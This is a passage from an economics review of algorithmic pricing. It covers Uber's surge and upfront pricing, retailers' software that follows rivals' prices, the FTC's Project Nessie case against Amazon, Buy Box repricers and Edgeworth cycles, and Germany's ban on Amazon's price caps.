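Defenders of surge pricing often cite a much larger estimate. In *Using Big Data to Estimate Consumer Surplus*, Cohen, Hahn and colleagues (2016) estimated that UberX, Uber's standard service, generated about $1.60 of consumer surplus for every dollar riders spent. That amounts to $2.9 billion in four American cities in 2015, and about $6.8 billion nationwide.

These figures measure the value of having UberX at all, not the gain from surge pricing. Someone who would pay up to $26 for a $10 ride gets $16 of surplus even if the fare never changes.

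Cohen and colleagues used data from Uber's surge pricing to estimate consumer surplus. With almost 50 million observations, they compared riders just above and just below the points at which Uber rounded its surge multipliers, a feature Castillo also used later. They did this at several price levels to estimate how many people would still ride at each fare. Consumer surplus is the area between that demand curve and the fare, so the result depends on the shape of the curve at high fares.

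*Ride-Hailing and Urban Transportation*, a recent review, reports both Cohen and colleagues' estimate and Castillo's, and notes that only Castillo's is for surge pricing alone. Cohen and colleagues' surplus of $6.8 billion, at $1.60 per dollar spent, implies that riders spent about $4.25 billion. If Castillo's 3.57 per cent applied to the whole country, surge pricing would have been worth roughly $150 million to them, far less than the $6.8 billion.

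### Taxi drivers who bid for passengers

In *Personalized Pricing and the Value of Time*, Buchholz, Doval and colleagues (2025) study what would happen if a ride-hailing company personalised its fares.

Microeconomic Insights' *Does Personalized Pricing Improve or Harm Welfare?* uses data from Liftago, a platform in Prague that connects riders with licensed taxi drivers. When someone requests a ride, drivers bid for the trip. The rider then chooses between offers with different prices and waiting times.

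These choices show how much riders value their time. Suppose one driver offers to come in ten minutes for $8 and another in five minutes for $9. A rider who picks the second offer is willing to pay at least 20 cents for each minute saved. One choice doesn't reveal much, but Buchholz and colleagues follow the same riders over many trips, so they can estimate how strongly each rider responds to prices and waiting times.

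A platform could use the same information to set its prices. Someone who always takes the fastest car will probably accept a higher price for it, while someone who waits for the cheapest one may need a discount. Buchholz and colleagues simulate this kind of pricing and let drivers change their bids in response.

Personalised pricing raises the platform's profit by about 8 per cent and drivers' profit by 13 per cent. Rider surplus falls by 2 to 3 per cent, although 62.5 per cent of riders gain. As at ZipRecruiter, a minority of customers who are less sensitive to price lose more in total than the majority gain.

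The loss to riders is much smaller than the 25 per cent that Dubé and Misra predicted for uncapped prices at ZipRecruiter. This may be because riders on Liftago can choose between several drivers' offers, while an employer on ZipRecruiter saw only one price. Both results come from simulations, and Liftago didn't charge these fares.

Drivers' gains on Liftago may not carry over to other apps. Liftago drivers name their own prices, so they can keep part of what riders are willing to pay, whereas Uber sets both what the rider pays and what the driver receives.

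### Upfront pricing and drivers' pay

In Houston in 2017, drivers' pay rose with fares. Uber took the booking fee and a commission of 24 to 28 per cent, and the driver got the rest. At the average commission, a surge multiplier of 1.5 raised the driver's pay for the five-mile trip from $5.16 to $7.74.

Uber has since replaced this system in many American cities with upfront pricing. An algorithm, rather than fixed rates per mile and minute, determines the driver's pay for each trip, according to The Markup's *Secretive Algorithm Will Now Determine Uber Driver Pay in Many Cities* (2022). Uber can now raise a rider's fare without raising the driver's pay by the same proportion.

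When Uber's commission varies from trip to trip, raising fares during shortages can still reduce demand enough to prevent wild goose chases, in which drivers waste time on long pickups. But higher fares attract drivers to busy areas only if drivers' pay rises too. Castillo's simulations keep the commission fixed, so they can't show how riders, drivers and the company share the gains when it varies.

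The most detailed evidence on the new system comes from Britain. *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It* (2025), by a team led by Reuben Binns at Oxford, analysed 1.5 million trips by 258 Uber drivers, who had obtained their own records under data protection law. The study calls the new system "dynamic pricing", although the system covers drivers' pay as well as fares.

In the year after the change, passengers paid more and Uber's median share of the fare rose, with its share reaching 50 per cent on some trips. Drivers earned less per hour after inflation and could no longer use similar past trips to predict their pay for a trip. Uber also took a larger percentage of more expensive fares, according to the University of Oxford's *New Oxford research reveals Uber's algorithmic pricing leaves drivers and passengers worse* (2025). In Houston in 2017, Uber took a larger percentage of cheaper fares,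 because the fixed booking fee made up more of the fare.

Uber rejected the study's conclusions (TaxiPoint, *Uber rejects University of Oxford study*, 2025). The findings on fares and hourly pay compare two periods, so changes in demand or driver numbers could explain part of the difference. The 258 drivers chose to take part and may not be typical. The evidence on Uber's share is stronger, because the researchers could calculate that share directly from the fare and driver pay for each trip.

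If upfront pricing raised all fares by about 4 per cent, it would cancel out the whole gain that Castillo estimates riders get from surge pricing.

The American evidence is less clear. *FairFare* (2025) describes a tool that collects trip records from drivers. In those records, the average customer paid $24.71, of which Uber kept $7.44, or 30 per cent. This share isn't directly comparable with the old commission of about 26 per cent, which excludes the booking fee. Under Houston's 2017 rules, Uber would have kept about $8.19 of a $24.71 fare, or 33 per cent. Because fees differ between cities, these figures don't show that Uber's share has either risen or fallen.

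Other figures for Uber's share are higher. Len Sherman of Columbia Business School estimated that Uber kept 40 per cent of fares by the third quarter of 2023, and that its drivers' average monthly income fell by 17 per cent that year, according to San Francisco Public Press' *Drivers Protest Uber's Black Box Fare System*. Uber disputes Sherman's findings. Monthly income can also fall because drivers work fewer hours for the same hourly pay.

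HR&A Advisors (2025) used Uber's earnings data to estimate that drivers made between $21 and $23 an hour after expenses in Chicago, Philadelphia and Portland in 2024. Those figures cover a single year, so they can't show whether upfront pricing raised or lowered pay.

It is also unclear whether Uber personalises drivers' pay. Amos Toh of Human Rights Watch told The Markup in 2022 that an algorithm could learn the lowest pay each driver would accept, but that there was no evidence of Uber doing this. The British finding that pay has become harder to predict could mean that the software treats drivers differently, or that it reacts to traffic and demand in ways that drivers' records don't show. To tell which, researchers would need to see what Uber offers different drivers for the same trip at the same moment.

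## Price records from large online retailers

Castillo studied Uber using the company's own records of requests, trips and drivers. Researchers who study competition between online shops rarely get such data, so they collect prices from the shops' public websites.

A program that visits product pages every hour can show that one retailer raised the price of a vacuum cleaner at 9 a.m. and another charged the same price by noon. Less frequent visits can miss the order of the changes. *Lead, Follow, or Go Your Own Way*, a study of online bookshops in 1999 and 2000, used daily prices. In one group of books whose prices Amazon had changed, Barnes & Noble changed 20 per cent of its own prices on the same day, but daily records can't show which shop changed its price first.

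Even hourly price records don't include the retailers' sales or costs. If two retailers raise the price of a product from $20 to $22, each may be earning $2 more per sale, or their supplier may have raised its price by $2. Researchers also can't calculate consumer surplus without knowing how sales respond to prices, so they must make assumptions about demand.

### Allergy drugs at five retailers

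In a 2023 study, Brown and MacKay tested their model of fast and slow firms, described earlier, on hourly prices. They recorded 3.6 million prices for seven brands of allergy drugs at Amazon, Walmart, Target, CVS and Walgreens between 10 April 2018 and 1 October 2019. They label the retailers A to E without revealing which is which.

| Retailer | When it changes prices | Share of products repriced on an average day | Price compared with A for identical products |
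|---|---|---|---|
| A | At any hour | 37% | – |
| B | At any hour | 9% | +7% |
| C | Daily, between 3 and 6 a.m. | 1% | +10% |
| D | Weekly, just after midnight on Sunday | 2% | +28% |
| E | Weekly, just after midnight on Sunday | 2% | +33% |

Brown and MacKay tested whether the fast retailers react to the slow ones by comparing weeks in which D changed a product's price with weeks in which it could have done so but didn't. In the three days after a change by D, retailer A made about 0.8 extra price changes for the same product, on top of an average of 5.7. Retailer B made 0.3 extra changes, on top of an average of 0.9. The results for E were similar. Brown and MacKay counted increases and decreases together, so the test doesn't show whether A and B followed their rivals up or down.

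The price gaps could also reflect differences in costs. To check shipping costs, Brown and MacKay compared the prices of packs of 30, 60 and 90 tablets, which often come in the same container. If the packs sell for $22, $34 and $46, for example, each extra 30 tablets adds $12, which leaves $10 that doesn't depend on the number of tablets. This fixed amount should include shipping. In the actual data, it was a little under $5 at both A and D, even though D's prices were 28 per cent higher, so shipping explains little of the gap.

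### From prices to consumer surplus

Brown and MacKay then calibrated a model of demand, choosing its numbers so that its results matched the observed ones. They had no sales figures, so they estimated market shares from Google searches for each retailer's name, alone and with the word "allergy". They also assumed that all five retailers had the same costs.

In the model, some customers consider only one retailer. Others choose between two, but find one website more convenient and switch to the other only if it is sufficiently cheaper. Brown and MacKay adjusted the number of customers in each group, how much customers value convenience, and the value of the product until the model reproduced the retailers' relative prices and estimated market shares.

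The retailers in the model set prices in order from slowest to fastest. D and E go first, then C, then B, then A, and each anticipates how the faster ones will respond. This makes the slower retailers less inclined to cut prices. Brown and MacKay compared the result with the competitive benchmark, in which all five set prices at the same time.

| Retailer | Price compared with the benchmark | Profit compared with the benchmark |
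|---|---|---|
| A | +4.5% | +22.0% |
| B | +10.1% | +6.4% |
| C | +5.1% | +11.1% |
| D | +1.9% | +4.5% |
| E | +1.7% | +3.8% |
| All five | +5.2% | +9.6% |

Consumer surplus is 4.1 per cent lower than at the benchmark. Total welfare is only 0.3 per cent lower, because most customers still buy and most of what they lose goes to the retailers. If the same percentages applied to all $6 billion of the retailers' annual online sales of personal care products, consumers would lose about $300 million a year. That calculation assumes the effect is the same for cosmetics as for allergy drugs.

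The price increase of about 5 per cent is much smaller than the gap of about 30 per cent between A and the weekly retailers. In the calibrated model, D and E can charge more mainly because more of their customers don't consider another website. Slow software doesn't cause the gap, since E would charge 36 per cent more than A even if all five retailers set prices at the same time, compared with 32 per cent at their actual speeds.

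The 5 per cent figure is a rough estimate. The model has eight adjustable numbers and is fitted to only five relative prices and five market shares, so its good fit is weak evidence that it describes demand correctly. The model also assumes that the fast retailers respond before the slow ones have sold much. In the price records, the fast retailers took two to three days to respond, a large part of the week in which D and E keep their prices fixed. Slower responses bring prices closer to the benchmark in Brown and MacKay's theory, so the true increase may be smaller.

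### Mergers

Brown and MacKay also used the model to simulate mergers between C and each of the other retailers.

| C merges with | Merged firm's price, simultaneous pricing | Merged firm's price, actual speeds | Consumer surplus, simultaneous pricing | Consumer surplus, actual speeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +7.6% | +10.8% | −3.3% | −6.9% |
| B | +7.0% | +14.5% | −3.7% | −6.4% |
| D | +3.8% | +8.7% | −1.8% | −3.1% |
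| E | +4.1% | +9.6% | −2.1% | −4.6% |

In the model, the merged firm raises its prices by an average of 10.9 per cent when the retailers differ in speed and by 5.6 per cent when they all set prices at the same time. Competition authorities usually assume that retailers set prices at the same time, so they could miss about half of a merger's effect on prices if the model is right.

Higher prices don't always make such a merger more attractive to the firms. A merger between C and D raises their combined profit by 0.5 per cent at the retailers' actual speeds, compared with 2.4 per cent under simultaneous pricing.

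Brown and MacKay suggest that regulators could ban software from using rivals' prices or limit how often firms change their own prices. Austria and Australia have regulated how often petrol prices can change.

### How Amazon responds to price increases

A more recent study by Eunsun Kim, a doctoral student at UCLA, shows which way prices move. Kim recorded the prices of 216 products, including headphones, smart-home devices and vacuum cleaners, about every two hours from 24 November 2024 to June 2025. The retailers included Amazon, Walmart, Target, Best Buy and Home Depot, and Kim matched the products by exact model and colour. For Amazon and Walmart, Kim excluded the prices of other sellers on their marketplaces. The records contain nearly 1.02 million prices, according to UCLA Anderson Review's *How Amazon Can Shape Prices by Responding to Rivals*.

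In more than 91 per cent of the two-hour periods in which a product's price changed, only one retailer had changed it. Kim could therefore usually tell which retailer had changed its price first.

Amazon raised its price in roughly 10 per cent of cases when no rival had just done so, and in more than 30 per cent shortly after a rival's increase. Part of that difference could arise because every retailer raises prices more often for some products or in some weeks. After accounting for differences between products, retailers, weeks and days of the week, Kim estimates that a rival's increase made Amazon about 16 percentage points more likely to raise its own price. A stricter test gives nearly 13 points, about 3.5 times the estimate for the other large retailers as a group.

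About 40 per cent of Amazon's responses to a rival's price increase matched the new price to within about a dollar or 1 per cent. Two weeks later, two thirds of the increases that Amazon had matched were still in place, compared with about half of those it hadn't matched.

A retailer can profit from matching a rival's price if customers prefer to buy from it when prices are equal. Suppose 100 people want headphones that cost each retailer $80 to supply. If Amazon and a rival charge the same price, 70 people buy from Amazon and 30 from the rival. If their prices differ, everyone buys from the cheaper one.

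| Amazon's price | Rival's price | Amazon's profit | Rival's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| $98 | $98 | $1,260 | $540 |
| $98 | $109 | $1,800 | $0 |
| $109 | $109 | $2,030 | $870 |
| $109 | $98 | $0 | $1,800 |

If the rival raises its price to $109, Amazon earns more by matching it than by staying at $98. But if Amazon raises its price first, the rival earns more by staying at $98. The increase therefore lasts only if the rival goes first and Amazon follows. Amazon could briefly earn more by charging $108, but the rival would make no sales at $109 and would soon cut its price again.

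When both charge $109, buyers pay $1,100 more in total than at $98. Amazon gets $770 of this and the rival gets $330.

Kim tested whether software could learn this behaviour by itself. Two Q-learning programs, which learn by trial and error from their profits, set prices against each other in a simulated market. One represented a dominant retailer, which attracted most of the customers when prices were equal and could respond to its rival more reliably. With both advantages, it matched more than 80 per cent of the rival's price increases, compared with about 15 per cent when neither program had an advantage. The ability to respond more reliably raised prices more than the larger share of customers did.

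The rival's program learned to raise prices first, and it risked losing sales until the dominant retailer's program followed. Yet most of the added profit went to the dominant retailer. When only the dominant retailer's program could learn, high prices didn't last.

That result depends heavily on the assumption that most customers choose the dominant retailer when prices are equal. Kim's price records contain no sales figures, so they can't confirm that Amazon earned most of the extra profit.

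### Could common costs explain the pattern?

Retailers can change prices one after another without reacting to each other. If a supplier charges every retailer $10 more for a vacuum cleaner, the retailers may all raise their prices within a day or two. In *More Amazon Effects*, Cavallo finds that online competition has made American retail prices more sensitive to nationwide changes in costs, such as fuel prices and exchange rates. Prices that rise together are therefore weak evidence that retailers are following each other.

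The order of the price changes is better evidence on whether common costs caused the pattern. In Brown and MacKay's data, retailers A and B could respond to a cost increase on a Wednesday, while D and E had to wait until Sunday, so A and B would usually change prices first if costs were the cause. Instead, their extra price changes came only after D or E had changed prices. Brown and MacKay also compared the hours before and after midnight on Sunday for the same product in the same week, so weeks when all the retailers were changing a product's price often can't alone explain the result. A cost change that took effect on a Sunday could still explain it.

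Kim found that Amazon's price increases were concentrated in the first few hours after a rival raised its price. Amazon also followed rivals far more often than the other large retailers did, although a supplier's price increase should affect them all. Frequent repricing doesn't easily explain this difference, because a retailer that reprices quickly should often be the first to raise prices when costs rise.

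Other parts of Kim's evidence fit either explanation. A lasting increase in a supplier's price would lead both retailers to keep their prices higher, which could explain why the increases that Amazon matched lasted longer. If a manufacturer ended a promotion on headphones, two retailers might return to the same list price within hours. Controlling for the product and the week separately wouldn't remove the effect of an event that affected one product in one week.

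Common costs are therefore unlikely to explain the whole pattern in either study, but they could explain part of it. To measure that part, researchers would need to know what each retailer paid its suppliers and when that cost changed.

### Project Nessie

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition law, sued Amazon in September 2023 and released more details of the case that November. Its complaint alleges that Amazon used an algorithm, code-named Project Nessie, to identify products for which it expected other online shops to copy a price increase. Amazon then allegedly raised its price and kept it high if they did (Fortune, 2023).

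Suppose Amazon sells a kettle for $30 and expects a rival's software to match any price up to $33. If Amazon charges $33 and the rival follows, customers can no longer avoid the increase by switching to the rival. Unlike the followers in Kim's study, Amazon would have taken the risk of raising its price first.

The FTC says that Amazon used its Nessie system to take more than $1 billion from American households, according to Insurance Journal (2023), though no trial has yet tested that figure. Courthouse News reports that the alleged use took place between 2014 and 2019. The agency also alleges that Amazon switched Nessie off during periods of public scrutiny and back on later. The FTC's complaint (2023) calls the system an unfair method of competition with no valid justification.

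Amazon says the FTC "grossly mischaracterizes" Nessie. In a statement quoted by GeekWire, the company said the project was meant to stop its price matching from pushing prices down to unsustainable levels. Amazon says Nessie ran on some products for a few years, didn't work as intended and ended several years ago.

The complaint describes another Amazon algorithm that is closer to what Kim observed. It never changes a price first but copies rivals' increases and cuts to the penny. The FTC argues that this discourages discounts, because a rival that cuts its price earns less per sale without winning many customers from Amazon. GeekWire quotes an Amazon prediction in the complaint that "prices will go up" as a result.

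Kim's data show that a dominant retailer can be linked to rising prices without being the first to raise them, so investigators who look only for price leaders could miss its role. She takes no position on whether the data show collusion. The data also can't confirm or refute the allegation about Nessie, because they begin about five years after its alleged use ended.

Fortune (2024) reported that in autumn 2024 Judge John Chun allowed the FTC's case to proceed but dismissed some claims by states that had joined it. In March 2025 New Jersey and Pennsylvania permanently lost their state-law claims over what Law360's *US Coverage* calls Amazon's "price hike project".

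In the same case, the FTC also says Amazon has denied marketplace sellers the Buy Box when it found their products at a lower price elsewhere. The journalist Emily Rhodes (2026) reports in *Price Fixing* that the agency and the states estimate Amazon's pricing rules cost American consumers more than $11 billion a year. That figure is separate from the $1 billion that the FTC attributes to Nessie.

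Amazon and the FTC answered each other's main pretrial requests on 25 November 2026, and their replies are due on 23 December. Judge Chun, who will decide the case without a jury, has scheduled the trial for 29 March 2027. The two sides have argued over whether to keep that date, because a related case in California may also be delayed, according to Law360's *Scheduling 'Cascade' Hangs Over Amazon's FTC, Calif. Trials*.

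## Third-party sellers on Amazon and Bol.com

Independent businesses, known as third-party sellers, account for about 60 per cent of sales on Amazon. About 560,000 of them were active on its American marketplace in 2021, according to *Pricing Patterns on Dual-Mode E-Commerce Platforms* (Eisfeld, Yan and Yu, 2026). Sellers of the same product share a page, and Amazon decides whose offer shoppers see first, whereas Walmart and Target each show the product on their own website.

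### A contest for one slot

Amazon puts all offers for the same product on a single page and usually chooses one of them for the Buy Box. Estimates of the share of sales that go through the Buy Box range from 83 per cent, cited by Eisfeld and colleagues, to 98 per cent, cited in *Determinants and Effects of Buy Box Suppression on Amazon* (Gleason, Zhang and Wilson, 2026). Amazon says its choice depends on price, delivery, customer service, availability and returns. Outside studies find that price matters most.

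Suppose two equally good sellers offer a phone stand that costs each of them $15 to supply, including fees. The Buy Box brings in 90 of every 100 sales. If both charge $25 and each holds the Buy Box half the time, each sells 50 stands and earns $500. If one drops its price to $24.90, it holds the Buy Box all the time, sells 90 stands and earns $891. The other sells 10 and earns $100.

A cut of ten cents therefore raises one seller's profit by 78 per cent and lowers the other's by 80 per cent. (The earlier discussion of platforms that steer buyers to cheaper sellers covers the theory.) A seller who checks prices once a day can lose most of a day's sales to a rival who checks them every 15 minutes, so sellers have a strong reason to buy a repricer.

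Calzolari and Hanspach (2024), in *Pricing algorithms out of the box*, found 185 pricing tools from 130 firms. Some tools cost only a few dozen euros a month. The survey relied on the suppliers' own descriptions, so it covers what the tools are supposed to do. Many follow fixed rules. One, for example, lets a shop stay €5 above its cheapest competitor as long as the price is also at least €5 above the shop's own cost. Others, according to their suppliers, learn how customers and rivals respond.

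Some tools let the seller choose between earning more per unit and selling more units. A seller clearing a warehouse may well choose to sell more units, although most economic models assume that software maximises profit. Calzolari and Hanspach also point out that a small seller with a cheap tool may benefit from a competitor's expensive one. If the expensive tool raises the competitor's price because demand is strong, the cheap tool can follow the increase.

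### Detecting repricers from outside

Marketplace pages don't show which sellers use pricing software. Chen, Mislove and Wilson (2016), in *An Empirical Analysis of Algorithmic Pricing on Amazon Marketplace*, looked for sellers whose prices changed often and closely tracked another price on the same page, such as the lowest offer or Amazon's own. They found more than 500 such sellers in four months of data on 1,641 best-selling products. These sellers won the Buy Box more often than others, even when they weren't the cheapest.

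Calzolari and Hanspach cite this study for an estimate that repricers set roughly 30 per cent of prices on Amazon's American marketplace, and they expect the share to have grown considerably since. The study's data are more than ten years old, but researchers still use versions of its method.

This method can misclassify a person who checks a rival's price every morning and matches it as a repricer, and it may miss software that responds mainly to stock levels.

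### Undercutting and resetting

If every repricer only undercuts the others, prices fall to the minimums the sellers have set. Some sellers avoid this by also instructing their repricer to raise the price. Calzolari and Hanspach describe commercial tools that undercut rivals by a fixed amount and reset the price to a high level at regular intervals.

In the phone stand example, suppose seller B's repricer sets its price $1 below seller A's, within a range of $17 to $25. Seller A's repricer also undercuts by $1, but raises its price to $26 when undercutting would take it below $18.

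| Step | Seller A | Seller B | Buy Box price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | **$26** (reset) | $17 | $17 |
| 2 | $26 | **$25** | $25 |
| 3 | **$24** | $25 | $24 |
| 4 | $24 | **$23** | $23 |
| 5 | **$22** | $23 | $22 |
| 6 | $22 | **$21** | $21 |
| 7 | **$20** | $21 | $20 |
| 8 | $20 | **$19** | $19 |
| 9 | **$18** | $19 | $18 |
| 10 | $18 | **$17** | $17 |

Seller A then resets its price and the cycle starts again. The average Buy Box price is $20.60. Without the reset, A would stay at $18 and B would keep the Buy Box at $17, so the reset raises the average price by 21 per cent.

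Both sellers earn more. If ten people buy from the Buy Box at each step, A earns $240 per cycle instead of nothing, and B earns $320 instead of $200. A loses very little by resetting, because it wasn't making any sales at $18. Where a seller does lose sales by resetting, it can limit the loss by resetting at night, when few people are shopping.

Economists call this pattern an Edgeworth cycle. In 2022, Leon Musolff documented such cycles among repricers on Amazon. According to *Algorithmic Collusion of Pricing and Advertising on E-commerce Platforms* (Zhao and Berman, 2025), he found that the algorithms induce competitors to raise their prices, which weakens competition. Neither seller in the example needs a learning algorithm or any contact with the other. B's owner may have wanted only to be the cheapest, but the instruction to stay $1 below A also raises B's price whenever A's price rises.

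The cycle makes buyers pay more than they would if the repricers only undercut. But if both sellers had previously set prices by hand and charged about $22, buyers would now pay less, at an average of $20.60.

The cycle also works only if every serious competitor follows the reset. If a third seller of the same quality always charges $19, A and B can't win the Buy Box at $25, so A gains nothing from the reset.

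### Bol.com

In *Algorithms in the marketplace*, Hanspach, Sapi and Wieting (2024) followed about 2,800 popular products for just over two months on Bol.com, the largest online marketplace in the Netherlands and Belgium. They found that sellers with pricing algorithms raised or lowered the Buy Box price depending on the competition they faced. Prices were particularly high when two algorithmic sellers competed with each other and had few other rivals. When there were many competitors, algorithmic sellers tended to lower prices.

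High prices with two algorithmic sellers are consistent with tacit collusion, but simple pricing rules could also produce them. Calzolari and Hanspach note that such rules can generate the typical price patterns on Bol.com. Sellers also choose which products to price with software. If they choose products with high margins and little competition, prices for those products would be high even without the software.

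### When sellers also bid for advertising

Sellers on Amazon compete for shoppers' attention in search results, which mix ordinary listings with sponsored ones that Amazon sells by auction. A seller bids an amount per click and pays only if someone clicks. Some companies now sell software that sets prices and advertising bids together. Zhao and Berman argue that such software can lower prices because it weakens competition between sellers.

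Suppose two sellers offer similar humidifiers that cost $20 each to supply, and it takes five clicks on an advert to make one sale. If both bid $1 per click, advertising adds $5 to the cost of each sale, for a total of $25. If both bid 20 cents, each still wins the top position about half the time, but the total cost per sale is only $21. The lower cost makes extra sales more profitable, so both sellers have a reason to charge less.

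High bids are therefore wasteful for the sellers as a group, although each gains from outbidding the other. If their software learns to keep bids low, both sellers save money and can pass some of the saving on to buyers.

The same software may learn to keep prices high, as in the earlier Q-learning experiments. Which effect is stronger depends on how many listings shoppers look at. If they compare both humidifiers, sellers gain a lot from avoiding price competition. If they look only at the first listing, they never see the other seller's price, so sellers have little price competition to avoid and compete mostly in the advertising auction.

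Zhao and Berman test this in a simulated market based on the one used by Calvano and colleagues. Some shoppers consider only the sponsored listing, and the rest consider both products. Each Q-learning program chooses among 15 prices and 10 bids, based on both sellers' last prices and its own last bid. Its table therefore has 337,500 cells, 100 times as many as in the earlier experiment, so the objection that Q-learning takes too long to be useful applies even more strongly.

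When all shoppers consider both products, the programs settle on a price of about 1.70, compared with a competitive price of about 1.47. As the share of shoppers who see only the advert grows, the competitive price rises because sellers bid more for the top position. The programs learn to bid much less than competitive sellers would. Once enough shoppers see only the advert, the programs' prices fall below the competitive level, and both consumer surplus and sellers' profits are higher than under competition.

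Zhao and Berman also prove that a crossing point exists. Two sellers that fully colluded on prices and bids would bid almost nothing. Their price would be above the competitive price when most shoppers compare products and below it when enough shoppers don't. Zhao and Berman expect other learning algorithms to produce results between full competition and full collusion, but the proof doesn't guarantee this.

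The competitive benchmark in this model includes the cost of advertising. In a market without advertising, competing sellers would charge no more than the colluding sellers do, and usually less. The software helps buyers by reducing the advertising cost that the auction created.

Amazon would lose advertising revenue but earn more commission from extra sales. If it set a minimum bid to recover the lost revenue, the programs would learn to bid just below it. In the simulation, the platform then shows one of the products at random and earns nothing from the advert. A higher commission works better for the platform, and buyers and sellers are still better off than under full competition at the same commission.

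### What the Amazon searches show

Zhao and Berman looked for this pattern in real markets by repeating 2,382 popular Amazon searches, such as "humidifiers for bedroom", every three hours from April 2024 to April 2025. They recorded the price and position of about two million products and treated each search term as a separate market.

Zhao and Berman couldn't observe how far shoppers look through the listings, so they inferred it from how sales change with a product's position. If a product's sales collapse when it moves from the third position to the twentieth, few people are looking that far down. But popular products also get better positions. To account for this, they used each product's position on the previous day, which can't reflect an unexpected change in its popularity today. They estimated sales from Amazon's best-seller rankings. By their estimates, people look through more listings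 for clothing and pet supplies than for office products and tools.

Zhao and Berman adapted Chen and colleagues' method to identify algorithmic pricing. They counted a product as algorithmically priced if its price had a correlation of at least 0.3 with the average price in its market. A correlation of 1 means that the two always move together, and 0 means that they are unrelated. On average, 31 per cent of sellers in a market met this standard.

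Their regression implies the following average prices.

| | Less use of algorithms | More use of algorithms |
|---|---|---|
| Shoppers look at many listings | $30.45 | $32.95 |
| Shoppers look at few listings | $93.81 | $73.90 |

Where shoppers look at few listings, prices are about $20 lower in markets with more algorithmic pricing. Where they look at many, the difference is $2.50, which is too small to distinguish from chance. The gap between these two differences is statistically significant, and it grows slightly when Zhao and Berman compare markets within the same product category.

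The pattern fits Zhao and Berman's theory but is weak evidence for the mechanism. They acknowledge that the data show a correlation, not a causal effect. The markets contain very different products, and average prices are more than twice as high in one row of the table as in the other. Even within a category such as tools, one search may return power drills and another screws. If repricers are more common among cheaper products, that alone could produce the $20 difference.

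Savings on advertising also can't easily explain a difference this large. The average click in the data costs $1.39. Even if software eliminated advertising costs and sellers passed on all the savings, prices would fall by $20 only if sellers had been paying for more than 14 clicks per unit sold, including units sold through ordinary listings. Clicks probably cost more in markets for expensive products, but the saving would still have to be very large.

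The measure of algorithm use is also flawed. A rise in shipping costs or a holiday sale can make many prices move together without any software. A repricer that tracks only the other offers on its own product page may set prices that correlate little with the average price of 60 different humidifiers. Even a perfect measure of automated pricing wouldn't show whether the same sellers also automate their bids, as the theory requires. A more direct test would compare what sellers with and without such software pay per click in the same market.

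### When Amazon removes the Buy Box

Sometimes Amazon features no offer, so shoppers have to click through to a list of sellers before they can buy. Researchers call this Buy Box suppression. Amazon's policy allows it to remove the Buy Box when prices "harm customer trust", but the FTC argues that Amazon uses suppression to punish sellers whose products are cheaper on other websites.

This could raise prices outside Amazon. Suppose a company makes toasters for $30 each. Every week it sells 90 on Amazon for $50 each, of which Amazon takes 15 per cent, and ten on its own website for $45 each. It earns $12.50 per toaster on Amazon and $15 on its website, or $1,275 a week in total. Amazon then notices the lower price on the website and removes the Buy Box.

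The company could match its website by charging $45 on Amazon, but its total profit would fall to $892.50 unless it sold more toasters. If it raised the website price to $50 instead, it would still earn $1,125 on Amazon even if nobody bought from the website. It will probably raise the website price, so shoppers will lose the cheaper option.

To find out what triggers suppression, Gleason and colleagues tracked 17,754 products every hour from 13 March to 7 May 2024, along with offers from 59,301 other websites. They chose products whose price or featured seller changed often. The Buy Box was missing in 6.4 per cent of hourly observations, compared with 1.5 per cent in a broader sample. Half of these absences lasted no more than six hours.

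Most of the triggers were on Amazon itself. In the hour when suppression began, the lowest price on Amazon jumped from 6 per cent below its usual level to 9 per cent above it, while prices on other websites hardly moved. If the featured seller raised its price by 15 per cent, the chance that suppression would start was about 5 per cent. If the featured offer disappeared, the chance was about 6 per cent when no other offer was as good, but less than 0.5 per cent when there was one equally good alternative.

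Lower prices elsewhere had a much smaller effect. A lower price at Walmart raised the chance of suppression in a given hour by 0.22 percentage points, compared with 4.29 points when the featured seller raised its price by at least 10 per cent. The normal risk is so low that even the 0.22-point increase is several times as large.

These results largely support Amazon's account of how it uses suppression, but they can't rule out the FTC's. If sellers already avoid offering lower prices elsewhere for fear of losing the Buy Box, researchers will see few such offers and few cases of suppression. The data also begin about six months after the FTC sued, when Amazon had good reason to be careful. An earlier study that tracked 3,500 products in 2020 did find that suppression was more likely when competitors were cheaper.

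Gleason and colleagues compared products whose Buy Box was suppressed with similar ones that kept it. Suppressed products fell sharply in Amazon's search results within an hour and disappeared from search adverts within 12 hours. After two days, their sales rank was 12 per cent worse. In these cases, the featured offer had just disappeared, so the poorer offers that remained may explain some of the lost sales. Prices on other websites showed no clear change within two days, though sellers may take longer to respond.

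Suppression may also limit the price cycles described above. When seller B follows A's reset, the Buy Box price of the phone stand jumps from $17 to $25. Both sellers could lose the Buy Box after an increase that large, so the rule that discourages discounts on other websites may also protect shoppers from sudden price increases on Amazon.

### Germany's ban on price controls

Amazon's contracts used to forbid sellers to offer their products more cheaply anywhere else online, including in their own shops. Germany's cartel office, the Bundeskartellamt, objected, and Amazon agreed to drop the clause, according to the office's *Proceedings against Amazon*. The office's more recent case concerns a much less explicit restriction, software that calculates price limits for sellers.

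The Bundeskartellamt (2025) said in a preliminary view in June 2025 that Amazon's algorithms calculate a changing price cap for each offer from current and past prices on Amazon and in other shops. Amazon removes offers that it classifies as pricing errors. It keeps offers with "significantly high" or "uncompetitive" prices out of the Buy Box, shows them less prominently in search results and may exclude them from advertising. PPC Land reports that, for the "uncompetitive" category, Amazon compares sellers' prices with those of outside retailers on an internal list.

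On 5 February 2026 the office prohibited these controls except in special cases, such as excessive pricing. It also ordered Amazon to hand over about €59 million, which is an estimate of what Amazon gained from the practice, not a fine. The sum is partial because the practice was continuing, according to *German watchdog bars Amazon price caps, orders €59m disgorgement* (Vimal, 2026).

The office objects to the price caps mainly because Amazon, which accounts for about 60 per cent of German online retail, competes with the sellers whose prices it limits. Sellers also can't tell how Amazon calculates the caps, which change often.

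Some caps may be too low for sellers to cover their costs. Suppose a lamp costs a seller €20 and Amazon's commission is 15 per cent. If another shop offers the lamp for €22 and Amazon uses that price as the cap, the seller keeps €18.70 after commission and must sell at a loss or give up the Buy Box. The office fears that some sellers will leave the marketplace.

The office also argued in its 2025 assessment that systematically matching the lowest price found elsewhere could deter other online shops from offering discounts. The FTC makes the same argument about the Amazon algorithm that copies rivals' price cuts. Price caps can therefore lower prices on Amazon today but weaken the competition that keeps prices low in the long run.

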